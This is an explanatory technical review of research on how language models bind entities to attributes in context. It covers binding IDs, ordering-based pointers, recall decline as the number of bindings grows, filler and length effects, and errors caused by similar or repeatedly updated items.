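# How many facts about different entities can a language model keep apart in its context, and why it mixes them up

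## What is in-context binding, and how do language models do it?

A language model does in-context binding when it links an entity to an attribute based on the text in its context. For example, a model that reads "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam" and can say who loves what has bound Ann to pie and Pete to jam. It could not have learned this in training, because this Ann and this Pete exist only in the sentence. The link must therefore be in the model's activations, the numbers it computes afresh for every text. A learned fact, such as the capital of France, is stored in the weights, the numbers set during training. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) drew this contrast in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* and gave the problem its current form. In an older version of the problem from psychology, a person who sees a green square beside a blue circle has to link green to the square and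 blue to the circle.

A model makes a binding error when it gives one entity an attribute that belongs to another. For example, when asked who loves pie, it answers "Pete", who appears in the text but loves something else. This differs from forgetting, where the model replies that the answer isn't in the text, and from invention, where it names someone who doesn't appear there. A reader who only checks that each word of the answer occurs in the text will miss a binding error. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) give the practical example of a configuration file, where a model has to remember the value of every variable at once.

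The load, K, is the number of bindings in the context. At K = 1 there is nothing to confuse. A model that has lost the pairings and picks at random among the K attributes is right half the time at K = 2 and one time in twenty at K = 20.

Most of the detailed evidence on binding comes from open models with up to 72 billion parameters, whose weights anyone can download and inspect. Researchers mostly tested these models on synthetic lists like the Ann-and-pie example. Outside researchers cannot inspect the leading commercial models this way, so claims about what happens inside them are extrapolations.

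### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly every current model is a transformer, a stack of layers. At each token the transformer keeps a running vector of several thousand numbers, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, write the step as a sum:

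stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + feed-forward output

Each layer adds to a token's vector, so one vector can hold several things at once in different directions, such as which word the token is and where it came in a list. Only attention moves information from one token to another, since the feed-forward part processes each token separately.

Attention is a weighted average. Each layer contains many attention heads. At the current token, each head computes a query vector and takes its dot product with a key vector from every token so far. This gives each of those tokens a score, which is high when the two vectors point the same way. The head turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one, each proportional to exp(score / √d), where d is the number of entries in a key vector. It then uses the weights to average another set of vectors, the values, one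 from each token. If a head at the end of "Who loves pie?" puts a weight of 0.9 on Ann's token and 0.1 on Pete's, the result is 0.9 times the value vector from Ann's token plus 0.1 times the one from Pete's.

In these models, a token also cannot attend to later tokens, so the vector at "Ann" cannot contain information about "pie", which comes later. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that the vector can still contain an address that a later token associates with pie, and most accounts of binding depend on that possibility.

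Researchers have two main tools for finding out what such a vector holds. One is the linear probe, which tests whether a piece of information is present by fitting a linear map from activations to their known labels. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts in which, for example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. From the activation at "Berlin" in a middle layer of Llama3-8B-Instruct, they predicted one number for the person the city belonged to (first in the text, second and so on) and another for the relation between them. A linear map that used only a handful of the activation's thousands of directions fit almost perfectly.

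A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it. Testing that requires changing the activations. When Dai and colleagues pushed them along the directions their probe had found, the model's accuracy fell sharply. Pushing them equally far along random directions had little or no effect.

The most common way to interfere with a model's computation is patching, also known as an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the model on two texts and replaces a chosen activation in one run with its counterpart from the other. If the answer stays the same, that activation played no part in it, and if the answer changes in the way a hypothesis predicts, that supports the hypothesis. The method depends on choosing the two texts carefully, since otherwise they may differ in several ways at once.

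### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt studied LLaMA and Pythia, two families of open models that are now several generations old. Their main task used two-sentence texts saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. When asked which city Bob lives in, the model must bind Bob to Thailand and recall that its capital is Bangkok.

Their proposal was that the model tags each pair with an abstract label, the binding ID, and puts the tag on both members. Number the pairs k = 1, 2 and so on. The tag then enters by plain addition:

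activation at the k-th entity = vector for the entity + bₑ(k)

activation at the k-th attribute = vector for the attribute + bₐ(k)

The two b vectors, one for the entity and one for the attribute, form the ID of pair k. They depend only on k, so if Alice is listed first, she gets the same ID as any other entity listed first would. When the question names Bob, the model finds Bob's ID and retrieves the attribute with the matching ID.

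This predicts that if the activation at "France" is replaced with that of another country from the same slot in another text, the model should place Alice in the new country and leave Bob where he was. Patching confirmed this. The tags should also work regardless of the tokens' positions. LLaMA and Pythia encode a token's position by a rotation inside each attention layer, which an experimenter can alter so that an activation seems to come from elsewhere in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt gradually swapped the two entities' positions this way, the answers hardly changed. When they did the same with the attributes, the probabilities drifted gradually, becoming somewhat higher for whichever attribute seemed to come later, regardless of whom it belonged to. They treated the drift as a bias and corrected for it in their scoring. That seems fair, since the drift favours late attributes for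 every question alike and so contains no information about which attribute belongs to which entity.

The most direct test changes the tags themselves. Feng and Steinhardt could not measure bₐ(1) alone, because it always comes mixed with the vector for some country, but they could estimate the difference bₐ(2) − bₐ(1). They subtracted the activations of first attributes from those of second attributes and averaged over 500 samples, so that the particular countries cancelled out. Adding this difference to the first attribute's activations and subtracting it from the second's swaps their tags and leaves the countries unchanged. They did the same for the entities. For LLaMA-30b on two pairs, accuracy against the original text was as follows:

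| Intervention | Question about the first entity | Question about the second entity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the attributes' IDs | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the entities' IDs | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Same steps with random vectors of equal size | 0.97 to 0.98 | 1.00 |

A score near zero means that the model gave the other person's city almost every time. If the intervention had only damaged the binding, the model would have guessed between the two cities and scored about 0.5. The experimenters had deliberately produced binding errors, and a second exchange on the other side restored the correct answers. The results with random vectors rule out the possibility that any change of that size would have the same effect.

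The model also uses the altered links when a question requires another step of reasoning. In a harder test of LLaMA-65b, the question added that the person living in Paris likes tan, the person in Edinburgh likes rust, and so on, then asked which colour Elizabeth likes. Accuracy was 0.73 and 0.79 for the two people. Swapping the IDs of either the people or the cities lowered it to between 0.24 and 0.28, and swapping both pairs brought it back to 0.71 and 0.77.

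Binding IDs also transfer between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the model's own IDs in a three-pair capitals task, where chance accuracy is 0.33, with IDs taken from other texts. Accuracy was 0.80 with IDs from texts about who likes which fruit, 0.71 with IDs from texts about coloured shapes, and 0.31 with random vectors. Models don't always bind through shared IDs, however. On a multiple-choice task, a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model instead stored each option's letter in the activation at the end of that option's text.

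These findings may not be specific to the two model families. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on texts containing two pairs of arbitrary tokens. Exchanging the IDs flipped the answer in 100% of cases. The same held for a plain feed-forward network with no attention, although how it matches entities to attributes is unknown. The result depended on the training data. The flip rate fell to 44% when each token served only as an entity or only as an attribute during training, and it was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens. Networks therefore appear to learn something like a binding ID when the pairings vary enough that no shortcut works. However, these networks were tiny and handled only two pairs, a much simpler setting than a large model reading a long document.

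### How close two IDs can lie

Feng and Steinhardt's most important finding for the study of errors is that binding IDs are points in a continuous space, rather than separate labels like variable names in a program. How well the IDs work depends on how far apart they are.

In an experiment on LLaMA-13b with two entity-attribute pairs, Feng and Steinhardt first shifted the second pair's ID to match the first's, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then added a new vector to each pair and tested whether this restored the binding. They drew these vectors from the plane spanned by the ID differences they had measured in three-pair texts, keeping one pair's vector fixed and moving the other's across a grid. Accuracy was high when the two vectors were far apart, even at points the model had presumably never produced in that setting, well outside the triangle formed by the three natural IDs. When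 the vectors were close together, accuracy was near 50%, because the model could retrieve both attributes but could not match them to their entities.

Feng and Steinhardt speculate that attention heads compare the IDs. If so, nearly equal IDs would be hard to tell apart, because they produce nearly equal attention scores. The ratio between two attention weights depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scaled scores differ by 3, the better match gets 95% of the weight the two share. If they differ by 0.1, it gets 52.5%, and the question receives a nearly even mixture of the right attribute and the wrong one.

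A limited region of space can hold only so many points at a given distance from one another, so the geometry suggests, but does not establish, a limit on how many bindings a model can keep apart. The experimenters placed these vectors by hand, with K = 2, so the experiment doesn't show whether the IDs a model produces on its own crowd together as a list grows.

### IDs as places in a list

In a simple list, the k-th pair has the k-th ID, so the ID's number matches the pair's position in the text. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) examined whether the ID represents that position. They gave Llama2-7B lists of seven objects in seven boxes. In one list, the coffee was in Box Z, the stone in Box M, the map in Box H, and so on. The model then had to complete a sentence about the contents of one box. From the activations at the box's name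 in that sentence, they extracted the directions of greatest variation. In the middle layers, one direction tracked order, with boxes mentioned first at one end and boxes mentioned last at the other. Dai and colleagues call this content an ordering ID.

Moving along the direction changed the answer. For Box Z, which held the coffee, one step gave the stone, two or three steps gave the map, and four gave the string. The coat, listed between the map and the string, never came up. The paper's explanation is that each place in the list occupies a stretch of the line, so a step of fixed size can fall short of the next stretch or jump over it. This fits well with the earlier geometry. If IDs lie along a line in order of mention, the ID most easily mistaken for the right one belongs to an adjacent pair.

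This result is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that a token's position hardly matters, because an item's order in the list is different from its token position. Dai and colleagues separated the two by putting filler of varying length, such as "I will find out that", in front of the list. The filler moves every token in the list further along, but the coffee still comes first and the stone second. The direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler, so the model appears to be roughly counting items rather than words.

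In another control, Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts so that objects and boxes were no longer related, for example by describing a bell and a Box F as merely "scattered around". The ordering pattern was nearly as strong as before, which weakens the link between order and binding. The direction therefore records the order of mention even when there is nothing to bind, and the model seems to use this record when a question requires a link. The researchers looked only at activations in the question part, so they could not show how the order gets into the list items.

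Real texts often give one entity several attributes, and a single number is not enough to tell them apart. The grid in the later probing work covers this case, with one direction for the order of the entity and another for the order of the relation. Dai and colleagues moved an attribute's activation around in this plane and found that each combination of entity and relation had its own cell. The right attribute scored highest inside its cell, and the score fell smoothly away from the centre, so these boundaries are also soft.

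### Pointers and lookbacks

An ordering ID encodes an item's position, but the model still has to use that position to retrieve the word. Prakash and colleagues traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct does this, using short stories in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. They asked the model what Bob or Carla believes a container holds.

Researchers found a recurring pattern that they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a reference such as "first character". It stores one copy, the address, at an earlier token, alongside a payload of content that may be useful later. It places the other copy, the pointer, at the token where it must produce the answer. The pointer forms the attention query and the address forms the key, and they match because both derive from the same reference. The model therefore attends to the earlier token and copies the payload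 to the answer token.

The model answers with two lookbacks. It first uses the order of the character and the container to find the order of the drink, then uses that to find the word for the drink.

One patching experiment shows the two stages. In the original story the drinks are beer and then coffee, and the correct answer is coffee. A second story swaps the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so the correct answer is tea, which comes first. Researchers copied the activation at the final token from the tea story into the coffee story. The model should answer tea if that activation contains the word itself, and beer if it contains only a pointer to the first drink. Neither story would produce beer without the patch. With patches at layers 34 to 52, the answer was beer. With patches after layer 56, it was tea in all 80 cases tested. The model first identifies the drink's position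 and then retrieves the word, so it can make a mistake at either stage.

Prakash and colleagues also studied Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which is much larger than the models that most of the evidence covers. But they ran their interventions only on stories that the model had answered correctly, so their results provide little direct evidence about how binding fails.

These experiments also used few pairs. With only two, there is a first and a last but no middle, so a model can get by with a very coarse sense of order. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) observe that the evidence for retrieval by order is strong with two or three groups of entities. In studies that went up to seven groups, retrieval by order predicted the model's behaviour under patching much less well. They argue that on longer lists, models combine a fact's position with two other ways of finding the answer,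 one using the word in the question and the other using a pointer from the answer word back to itself.

### Four explanations of the errors

Accuracy figures alone cannot show which step fails. Ravulapalli and Chadha make the point with a small formula. Let b be the chance of a lucky guess, s the probability that the model still holds the binding, and a the probability that it reaches a binding it holds. Then

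recall = b + (1 − b) × s × a

With 25 possible answers, b is 0.04. A model then scores 50% whether it keeps 48% of its bindings and retrieves all of those, or keeps all of its bindings and retrieves 48% of them. The formula is a deliberate simplification, and transformers need not work in these two stages, but the same accuracy can still result from either failure. Telling whether a model lost a binding or failed to retrieve it takes evidence from inside the model.

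Researchers have proposed four explanations for why models mix up facts about different entities. Crosstalk is noise between stored bindings whose vectors overlap. Position confusion occurs when the pointer to a place in the list is too imprecise to exclude the places beside it. In attention dilution, attention is spread over many other tokens, which leaves less for the right one. Readout interference happens at the last step, when the model has found the right item but content from other items leaks into the decision and changes the answer.

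## How does recall fall as bindings are added?

Ravulapalli and Chadha measured recall with short artificial texts. Each text begins with K pairs, each written as an entity, a colon and a one-token task, which they call an obligation. D tokens of unrelated filler follow, where D can be zero. The text ends with a prompt such as "The task for Ann is:", where Ann is a randomly chosen entity from the K pairs. The answer counts as correct if the model scores the right obligation highest among 25 options, so chance accuracy is 0.04.

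The recall curve plots accuracy against K. It starts at the single-binding ceiling, the model's accuracy when the text holds only one pair. That ceiling was between 0.92 and 0.99 for eleven of the twelve models with full curves, and 0.59 for the twelfth, Pythia-160M. K50 is the load at which recall has fallen halfway from the ceiling to chance. For example, a model with a ceiling of 0.94 reaches its K50 when recall drops to 0.49. A cruder measure, k\*, is the smallest load tested at which recall is below the halfway mark.

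Both measures start from the model's own ceiling, so a model doesn't get a low capacity just because it does badly on the question format. This doesn't work when the ceiling is close to chance, so the researchers left out Pythia-70M, which scored 0.07 with a single pair.

The halfway mark is also easy to pass when there are few pairs. A model that has lost every pairing and picks at random among the obligations in the text is still right half the time with two pairs. With a ceiling of 0.95, the halfway mark is 0.495, so this model would get a k\* of 3 without binding anything. Several of the models scored exactly 3, which is therefore only weak evidence of binding.

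### Gradual decline or sudden collapse?

The same k\* can describe a gradual or a sudden fall in recall. A model has a k\* of 10 whether its recall falls from 0.51 to 0.49 between nine and ten pairs or from 0.90 to 0.10. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that a scoring rule can make an ability that improves smoothly as models grow seem to appear suddenly. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the score requires five correct tokens in a row, the score is roughly p⁵, so it rises from 0.33 to 0.77 when p rises from 0.80 to 0.95. On arithmetic problems, the GPT-3 family's sudden improvements became smooth when the researchers rescored the same outputs by how far each answer was from the right one.

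Some jumps remain even under a continuous measure, so whether a curve is smooth has to be checked in the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), small models learned addition from different random starting points, and their results still fell into separate clusters when measured by the largest loss on any single token.

For binding, the data point to a gradual decline. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran twelve models of up to 3 billion parameters on loads of up to 64 pairs, and fitted each curve with

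retained performance = 1 / (1 + (K / K50)^β)

where retained performance is the share of above-chance recall that is left, and β sets the steepness. The fitted values of β ran from 0.5 to 1.8 over the eleven models whose K50 fell within the tested loads. Even at the steepest, the load has to grow more than elevenfold for retained performance to fall from 90% to 10%. A curve of this form is smooth whatever the data look like, so the fit alone can't exclude a sharper drop somewhere. But the scoring rule gives no credit for a close second, which tends to exaggerate jumps, and the fitted decline was slow anyway. Separate experiments in *The Cost of Compression* (2026) also found that errors increased with the number of facts in the prompt, using questions that did not repeat the facts' wording.

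Recall declines much sooner in some models than in others. In a broader test of models with up to 12 billion parameters, k\* ranged from 3 to 24 across the 29 models that could hold at least one pair. Three models reached 24, the limit set by the number of entities available, so their real values may be higher. At K = 8 with no filler, recall in eight models ranged from 0.27 to 0.96, with a median of 0.54. Picking at random among the eight obligations in the text would give 0.125, so even the weakest model had kept some pairings.

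The numbers also depend on the test setup. OPT-1.3B had a k\* of 10 in the broad test, but a K50 of 38 when the researchers measured it again with new code. The GPT-2 models had a k\* of 3 in the first test but could not reliably hold one pair in the second. Comparisons within one setup are safer than claims that a model can hold a certain number of bindings.

K50 is also a poor guide to how many bindings a model can handle reliably. According to the fitted formula, 90% of performance remains at a load of K50 / 9^(1/β). A model with a K50 of 20 and a β of 1 would drop below 90% at just over two pairs, while a model with a K50 of 12 and a steeper curve (β of 1.8) would stay above 90% until between three and four. Ravulapalli and Chadha showed from the formula that rankings could reverse in this way but did not report an actual case. However, the models with higher K50 tended to have shallower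 curves, the pattern that would produce such a reversal.

### What filler does

Filler lengthens the text without adding anything to bind. When Ravulapalli and Chadha put 256 tokens of filler between the pairs and the question, accuracy fell by a median of 0.137 even with a single pair. The drop was 0.016 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.538 for Pythia-410M. These single-pair losses can't be binding errors, because the text contained no second entity to confuse with the first.

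The filler roughly halves capacity if capacity is measured against the ceiling without filler, but barely changes it if measured against the lowered ceiling. With the ceiling without filler, K50 fell to a median of 0.535 of its earlier value, and it fell in 10 of 11 models. With the lowered ceiling, the median was 0.963, and K50 fell in only 5 of 9 models.

The two results are compatible. Let p(K) be recall with filler at load K, let b be chance, and let C₀ and C be the single-binding ceilings without and with filler. Measured from the lowered ceiling, the share of performance that remains at load K is

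r(K) = (p(K) − b) / (C − b)

The share of single-binding performance that survives the filler is

g = (C − b) / (C₀ − b)

Multiplying the two cancels C − b and leaves performance measured from the original ceiling:

g × r(K) = (p(K) − b) / (C₀ − b)

Measured against the lowered ceiling, K50 is the load where r(K) = 1/2. Measured against the original ceiling, it is the load where g × r(K) = 1/2, or r(K) = 1/(2g). Since g is below 1, 1/(2g) is greater than 1/2, so a falling curve drops below it at a smaller load. If g is less than 1/2, recall is below half the original ceiling even with a single pair.

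As an example, take a model with a ceiling of 0.94 that loses an eighth of its above-chance recall each time the load doubles. Suppose filler lowers the ceiling to 0.76 and changes nothing else. Then g = 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.8, and recall is as follows:

| Pairs (K) | Share that remains, r(K) | Recall without filler | Recall with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
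| 4 | 0.750 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.625 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 0.500 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

Filler lowers recall at every load, but each extra pair has the same proportional effect as before. Without filler, recall falls to 0.49, halfway between its ceiling and chance, at 16 pairs. With filler, it falls to 0.49 at 8 pairs, so capacity appears to halve if the threshold stays fixed. However, filler also lowers the ceiling, which moves the halfway point to 0.40, and the model still reaches that at 16 pairs. Someone who needs 80% recall can use the table instead of either version of K50. It shows that the model can handle two pairs at that level without filler, but not even one with filler.

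A lower ceiling may explain the results for many of the twelve small models, but it fits badly with another of the paper's experiments. Ravulapalli and Chadha kept K at 8 and gradually increased the filler in eight models, including some larger ones. Four of these started at 0.70 or higher, but at 256 tokens all eight scored between 0.10 and 0.31, close to random picking among the listed obligations. If filler only lowered the ceiling, above-chance recall would shrink by the same factor g at every load. The smallest fall any of the four stronger models could have had, from 0.70 to 0.31, requires a g of 0.41. A model with a ceiling of 0.95 would then score only 0.41 with a single pair, a loss as large as Pythia-410M's, the worst of the twelve. It seems more likely that in these models filler does extra damage when there are several pairs to keep apart.

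### More pairs also make a longer text

Adding pairs also lengthens the text, so the recall curve combines the effects of more pairs and longer text. At roughly four tokens each, 64 pairs are as long as the filler block. Ravulapalli and Chadha acknowledge the problem and propose varying the number of distinct pairs while keeping the total length and the queried pair's position fixed.

Other researchers have built parts of this control. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) kept the length fixed in a test with repeated keys and varied how many keys the model had to report on. *Screening Is Enough* (2026) describes the reverse, where the text grows but the number of keys stays at 26, one for each capital letter.

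Length alone can lower accuracy. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, placed the facts at the start of a text and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens in between. One of their tasks, which is close to a binding test with a fixed load, gives the values of 50 variables and asks the model to add up three of them. Llama-3.1-8B got 97% of these sums right when the question followed immediately. The researchers then inserted filler and masked it so that the model could not attend to it. Accuracy fell by 35 percentage points with 7,500 masked tokens and by 50 points with 30,000. Mistral-7B, which started at 66%, lost 34 points with 30,000. Since the masked tokens could not draw attention away from the facts, the greater distance between the facts and the question must have caused the drop.

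Du and colleagues conclude that length hurts models even when they retrieve everything perfectly. They infer perfect retrieval from a separate run in which the models could usually recite the facts word for word. For the variables task, this evidence is too weak, because a model can copy out a list in order without being able to find the value of one named variable, and adding up three variables requires finding each value. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from failed lookups. In another version, the researchers put blank space before the facts and kept the question right next to them. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points, so the distance between the facts and the question can't be the whole explanation.

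Stronger models held up much better. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, both now old, got every sum right with 30,000 tokens of blank space. In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 6,550 questions about real documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Within each type of task, scores were about 1.7 points lower at the 75th percentile of length than at the 25th, other things being equal. The difference was 2.0 points when the relevant passages were widely scattered and 1.1 when they were close together. These effects are small, and they are correlations across existing questions, not the results of changing one thing at a time. But they suggest that length affects current models more when the answer depends on material from many places.

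The number of items can matter more than the length of the text. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave sixteen models up to 2,000 short items, such as film reviews, and asked for a total, such as the number of positive ones. Padding each item with irrelevant sentences more than doubled the length but barely changed the success rate. Across all the runs, the correlation with success was −0.61 for the number of items and −0.37 for length. When the number of items was fixed, length had almost no correlation with success. This supports the idea that the number of items affects performance separately from length. It doesn't show how large the effect is for binding, because counting reviews requires the model to process every item rather than look up one pair.

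Length probably explains part of the decline at high loads for the models in the binding experiment. It could explain most of the decline in Pythia-410M, which loses more than half its accuracy when only filler is added. But length can hardly explain the decline of a model that falls to the halfway mark with three pairs, which take up only about a dozen tokens.

### When one answer needs several bindings

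The recall curve gives the chance of answering one question about one pair. Real tasks often need several bindings at once, and then even a high score can be misleading. Suppose a job depends on ten bindings, and the model recalls each of them 95% of the time. In 100 texts, each binding fails in five. If no two failures ever fall in the same text, they spoil 50 texts, and the model gets everything right in only half. If all the failures fall in the same five texts, it gets everything right in 95. The general rule, which Ravulapalli and Chadha state for m bindings with recall p₁ to pₘ, is

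1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₘ)] ≤ joint success ≤ the smallest p

When the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero. If the errors are independent, joint success is the product of the individual rates, here 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To guarantee 95% joint success on ten bindings, however the errors are distributed, each binding needs a recall of 99.5%. At a model's K50, where recall is near one half, no joint success is guaranteed. If the errors were independent, the model would get all ten bindings right in about one text in a thousand.

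The same arithmetic can make a model's score fall steeply even when its accuracy on each item stays constant. In the models that Chen and colleagues tested, accuracy fell slightly up to about 100 items and steeply after that. At 2,000 items, no model got more than 20% of its totals right. A model that judged each item correctly 99.9% of the time, regardless of the number of items, would show a similar decline if one mistake made the total wrong. It would get about 90% of totals right with 100 items, 37% with 1,000 and 14% with 2,000. The real models also had other problems, such as giving answers in an unreadable format, so this arithmetic explains only part of their decline.

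It is hard to predict how a model's errors will cluster. When Chen and colleagues had models write out a judgement for every item, Grok 4 Fast averaged 117 wrong judgements in the runs where it made any, while Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged between five and six. At the same overall error rate, more runs are perfect when errors are concentrated in a few runs than when they occur independently.

Ravulapalli and Chadha asked only one question per text, so how often a model can recall every binding in a text remains to be measured. The closest large measurement is of instructions. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave fifteen models up to twelve instructions at a time, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. With eight instructions, the models followed each one 41% of the time on average, and all eight 5.7% of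 the time. Vasileva found that failures within a model were nearly independent, yet 0.41 to the eighth power is less than 0.1%, far below 5.7%. Much of the difference probably arises because the 41% averages over strong and weak models and over easy and hard instructions. A few strong models on easy instructions can account for most of the perfect answers. An average recall score for bindings hides the same kind of variation.

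### Lost, or kept but out of reach?

The earlier formula, recall = b + (1 − b) × s × a, left open whether a low score comes from lost bindings (a low s) or from bindings the model kept but didn't reach (a low a). It might seem that a whole curve, measured at many loads and with different amounts of filler, could settle the matter. Ravulapalli and Chadha prove that it can't. For any recall curve at or above chance, define

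u = (recall − b) / (1 − b)

at every load and filler length. Setting s = u and a = 1 reproduces the curve exactly, with every failure a lost binding. Setting s = 1 and a = u also reproduces it exactly, with every binding intact and every failure a failure of access. Adding more loads, more filler lengths or more trials only gives u more precisely. In the worked example above, recall at eight pairs fell from 0.60 to 0.49 with filler, so u fell from 0.59 to 0.47. That could mean that fewer bindings survived or that fewer were within reach.

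Filler that comes after the pairs can't change the activations at the pairs, because tokens can't attend to later ones. It must lower recall afterwards, when the model retrieves information from those activations or uses it. The effect of adding pairs is harder to explain, because each new pair can affect the activations of the pairs after it and also gives the model one more candidate to choose from when the question comes.

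## What do similar items, repeated updates and shuffled order add?

In the lists that Ravulapalli and Chadha used, every entity appears once and keeps the same task. In real texts, two customers can have almost the same name, a patient's blood pressure can change several times a day, and a contract can name the parties in one order and their duties in another. Each of these can cause errors even when the number of bindings stays the same.

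### Similar items

The clearest evidence on similarity comes from models that read images as well as text. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. In one test, taken from psychology, the models had to say whether a picture contained a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell steeply as the number of objects grew. When the target was a green circle among red circles, the models were right every time, even with 50 red circles. Extra objects lowered accuracy only when neither colour nor shape alone was enough to pick out the target.

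In another test, the models had to list every object in a picture of 8 to 15 objects. Campbell and colleagues measured the risk of confusion by counting feature triplets, sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features may report a yellow X. Two scenes with four objects each show how much the count can differ:

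| No shared features | Shared features |
|---|---|
| red square | red square |
| green circle | red circle |
| blue triangle | blue circle |
| yellow star | blue triangle |

The two scenes have the same number of objects, but the left one has no triplets and the right one has two. In the right scene, the red square, red circle and blue circle could lead a model to report a false blue square, and the red circle, blue circle and blue triangle could lead it to report a false red triangle. Campbell and colleagues found that errors rose with both the number of triplets and the number of objects, so the number of objects alone doesn't explain the errors.

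Guessing can't explain the effect of triplets. A model that identified every colour and shape correctly but paired them at random would get, on average, one of the four objects right in the left-hand scene and 2.7 in the right-hand one. This is because a random pairing is more likely to be right when features repeat. Such a model would do better when objects share features, but the real models did worse.

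A counting test from the same work is weaker evidence about binding. The models counted best when all the objects differed and worst when all were identical. But if every object is a red square, swapping their features changes nothing, so a wrong count must mean that the model failed to tell the objects apart.

Later work supports the link between shared features and errors. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports more binding errors when objects in a scene share features. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) found that attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B went mostly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. Training models to write down each object's coordinates, one object at a time, eliminated the binding errors.

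Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, proposed a way to measure binding without relying on a model's answers. Let F say which features are in a scene, O which objects (combinations of features) are in it, and let Z be the model's internal representation. Their measure is

share of binding captured = I(O; Z | F) / H(O | F)

The denominator is the uncertainty about the objects that remains once the features are known. The numerator is how much of that uncertainty Z removes. In the image encoder CLIP, the share removed fell as the numbers of colours and shapes each grew from one to seven. That experiment also added objects, so it doesn't isolate the effect of similarity.

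In another encoder, DINOv2-Large, probes recovered 94% of the binding information from the vectors for separate image patches, but only 42% from the single vector that summarises the whole image. This suggests that the encoder represents most of the pairings but loses many of them when it compresses many objects into one vector. However, the evidence comes only from probes, and these encoders handle only images.

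For text, the best test of similarity keeps the number of facts fixed at four. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) hid four key-value pairs in a text of about 16,000 tokens and asked for the value of one key. Each key was a string of four words, such as "daughter-others-prop-sudo", and the researchers varied how many words the keys shared. They compared small models of 665 million parameters that differed in how they encode position. Some encode it in every layer. In the others, half the layers encode position but see only the nearest 128 tokens, while the rest see the whole text but don't encode position.

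| Words in common | Position in every layer | Position only in short-range layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 97.0% | 88.2% |
| 1 of 4 | 90.8% | 73.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 84.6% | 57.4% |
| 3 of 4 | 70.8% | 52.6% |

Similar keys lowered the scores of both kinds of model by at least 26 points, even though the number of bindings stayed the same. Enouen and Galhotra attribute the gap between the columns to how the models find the answer. Their patching experiments showed that the model with less position information relies more on the words of the key and less on its place in the text, and the words do little to distinguish keys that are nearly alike. The same model did far better than the other when asked to return all the matching values, because it then had no competing keys to reject.

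The effect of similar distractors depends on the task. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) tested open models such as Qwen3-14B. When the distractors became more similar, accuracy fell from 52% to 21% on analogies and from 88% to 80% on maths problems, but rose from 94% to 98% on a third task. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports a small test in which replacing just one of fifty harmless distractors with a near-copy of the target lowered accuracy by about a third.

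### Values that no longer hold

Repeated updates to one key are the extreme case of similar items, because the keys are identical. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun gave models a stream of updates such as "tools: saw; landform: valley; tools: chisel; landform: dune" and asked for the latest value of each key, here chisel and dune. The full test had 46 keys with 3 to 400 updates each, in random order except that the same key never appeared twice in a row. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters and included the leading commercial models of spring 2025.

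This tests how well the model can set aside old bindings, rather than how it handles load. The number of old bindings grows with each update, while the number of current ones stays at 46, even when 400 updates per key bring the stream to 18,400 pairs.

Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. Going from 3 updates to 400 takes about seven doublings, so a model that falls from 100% to zero over that range loses about 14 points per doubling. All but one of the medium-sized models fell to zero. The largest models also declined but stayed relatively accurate.

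With only three updates per key, the medium and large models scored 100%. They could therefore report 46 current values, and their errors with more updates came from the old values. But the test makes different keys easy to keep apart, because each key is a category and its values are members of that category. A model can use general knowledge to match "chisel" to "tool" rather than "landform". A perfect score therefore doesn't show that a model could hold 46 arbitrary pairs.

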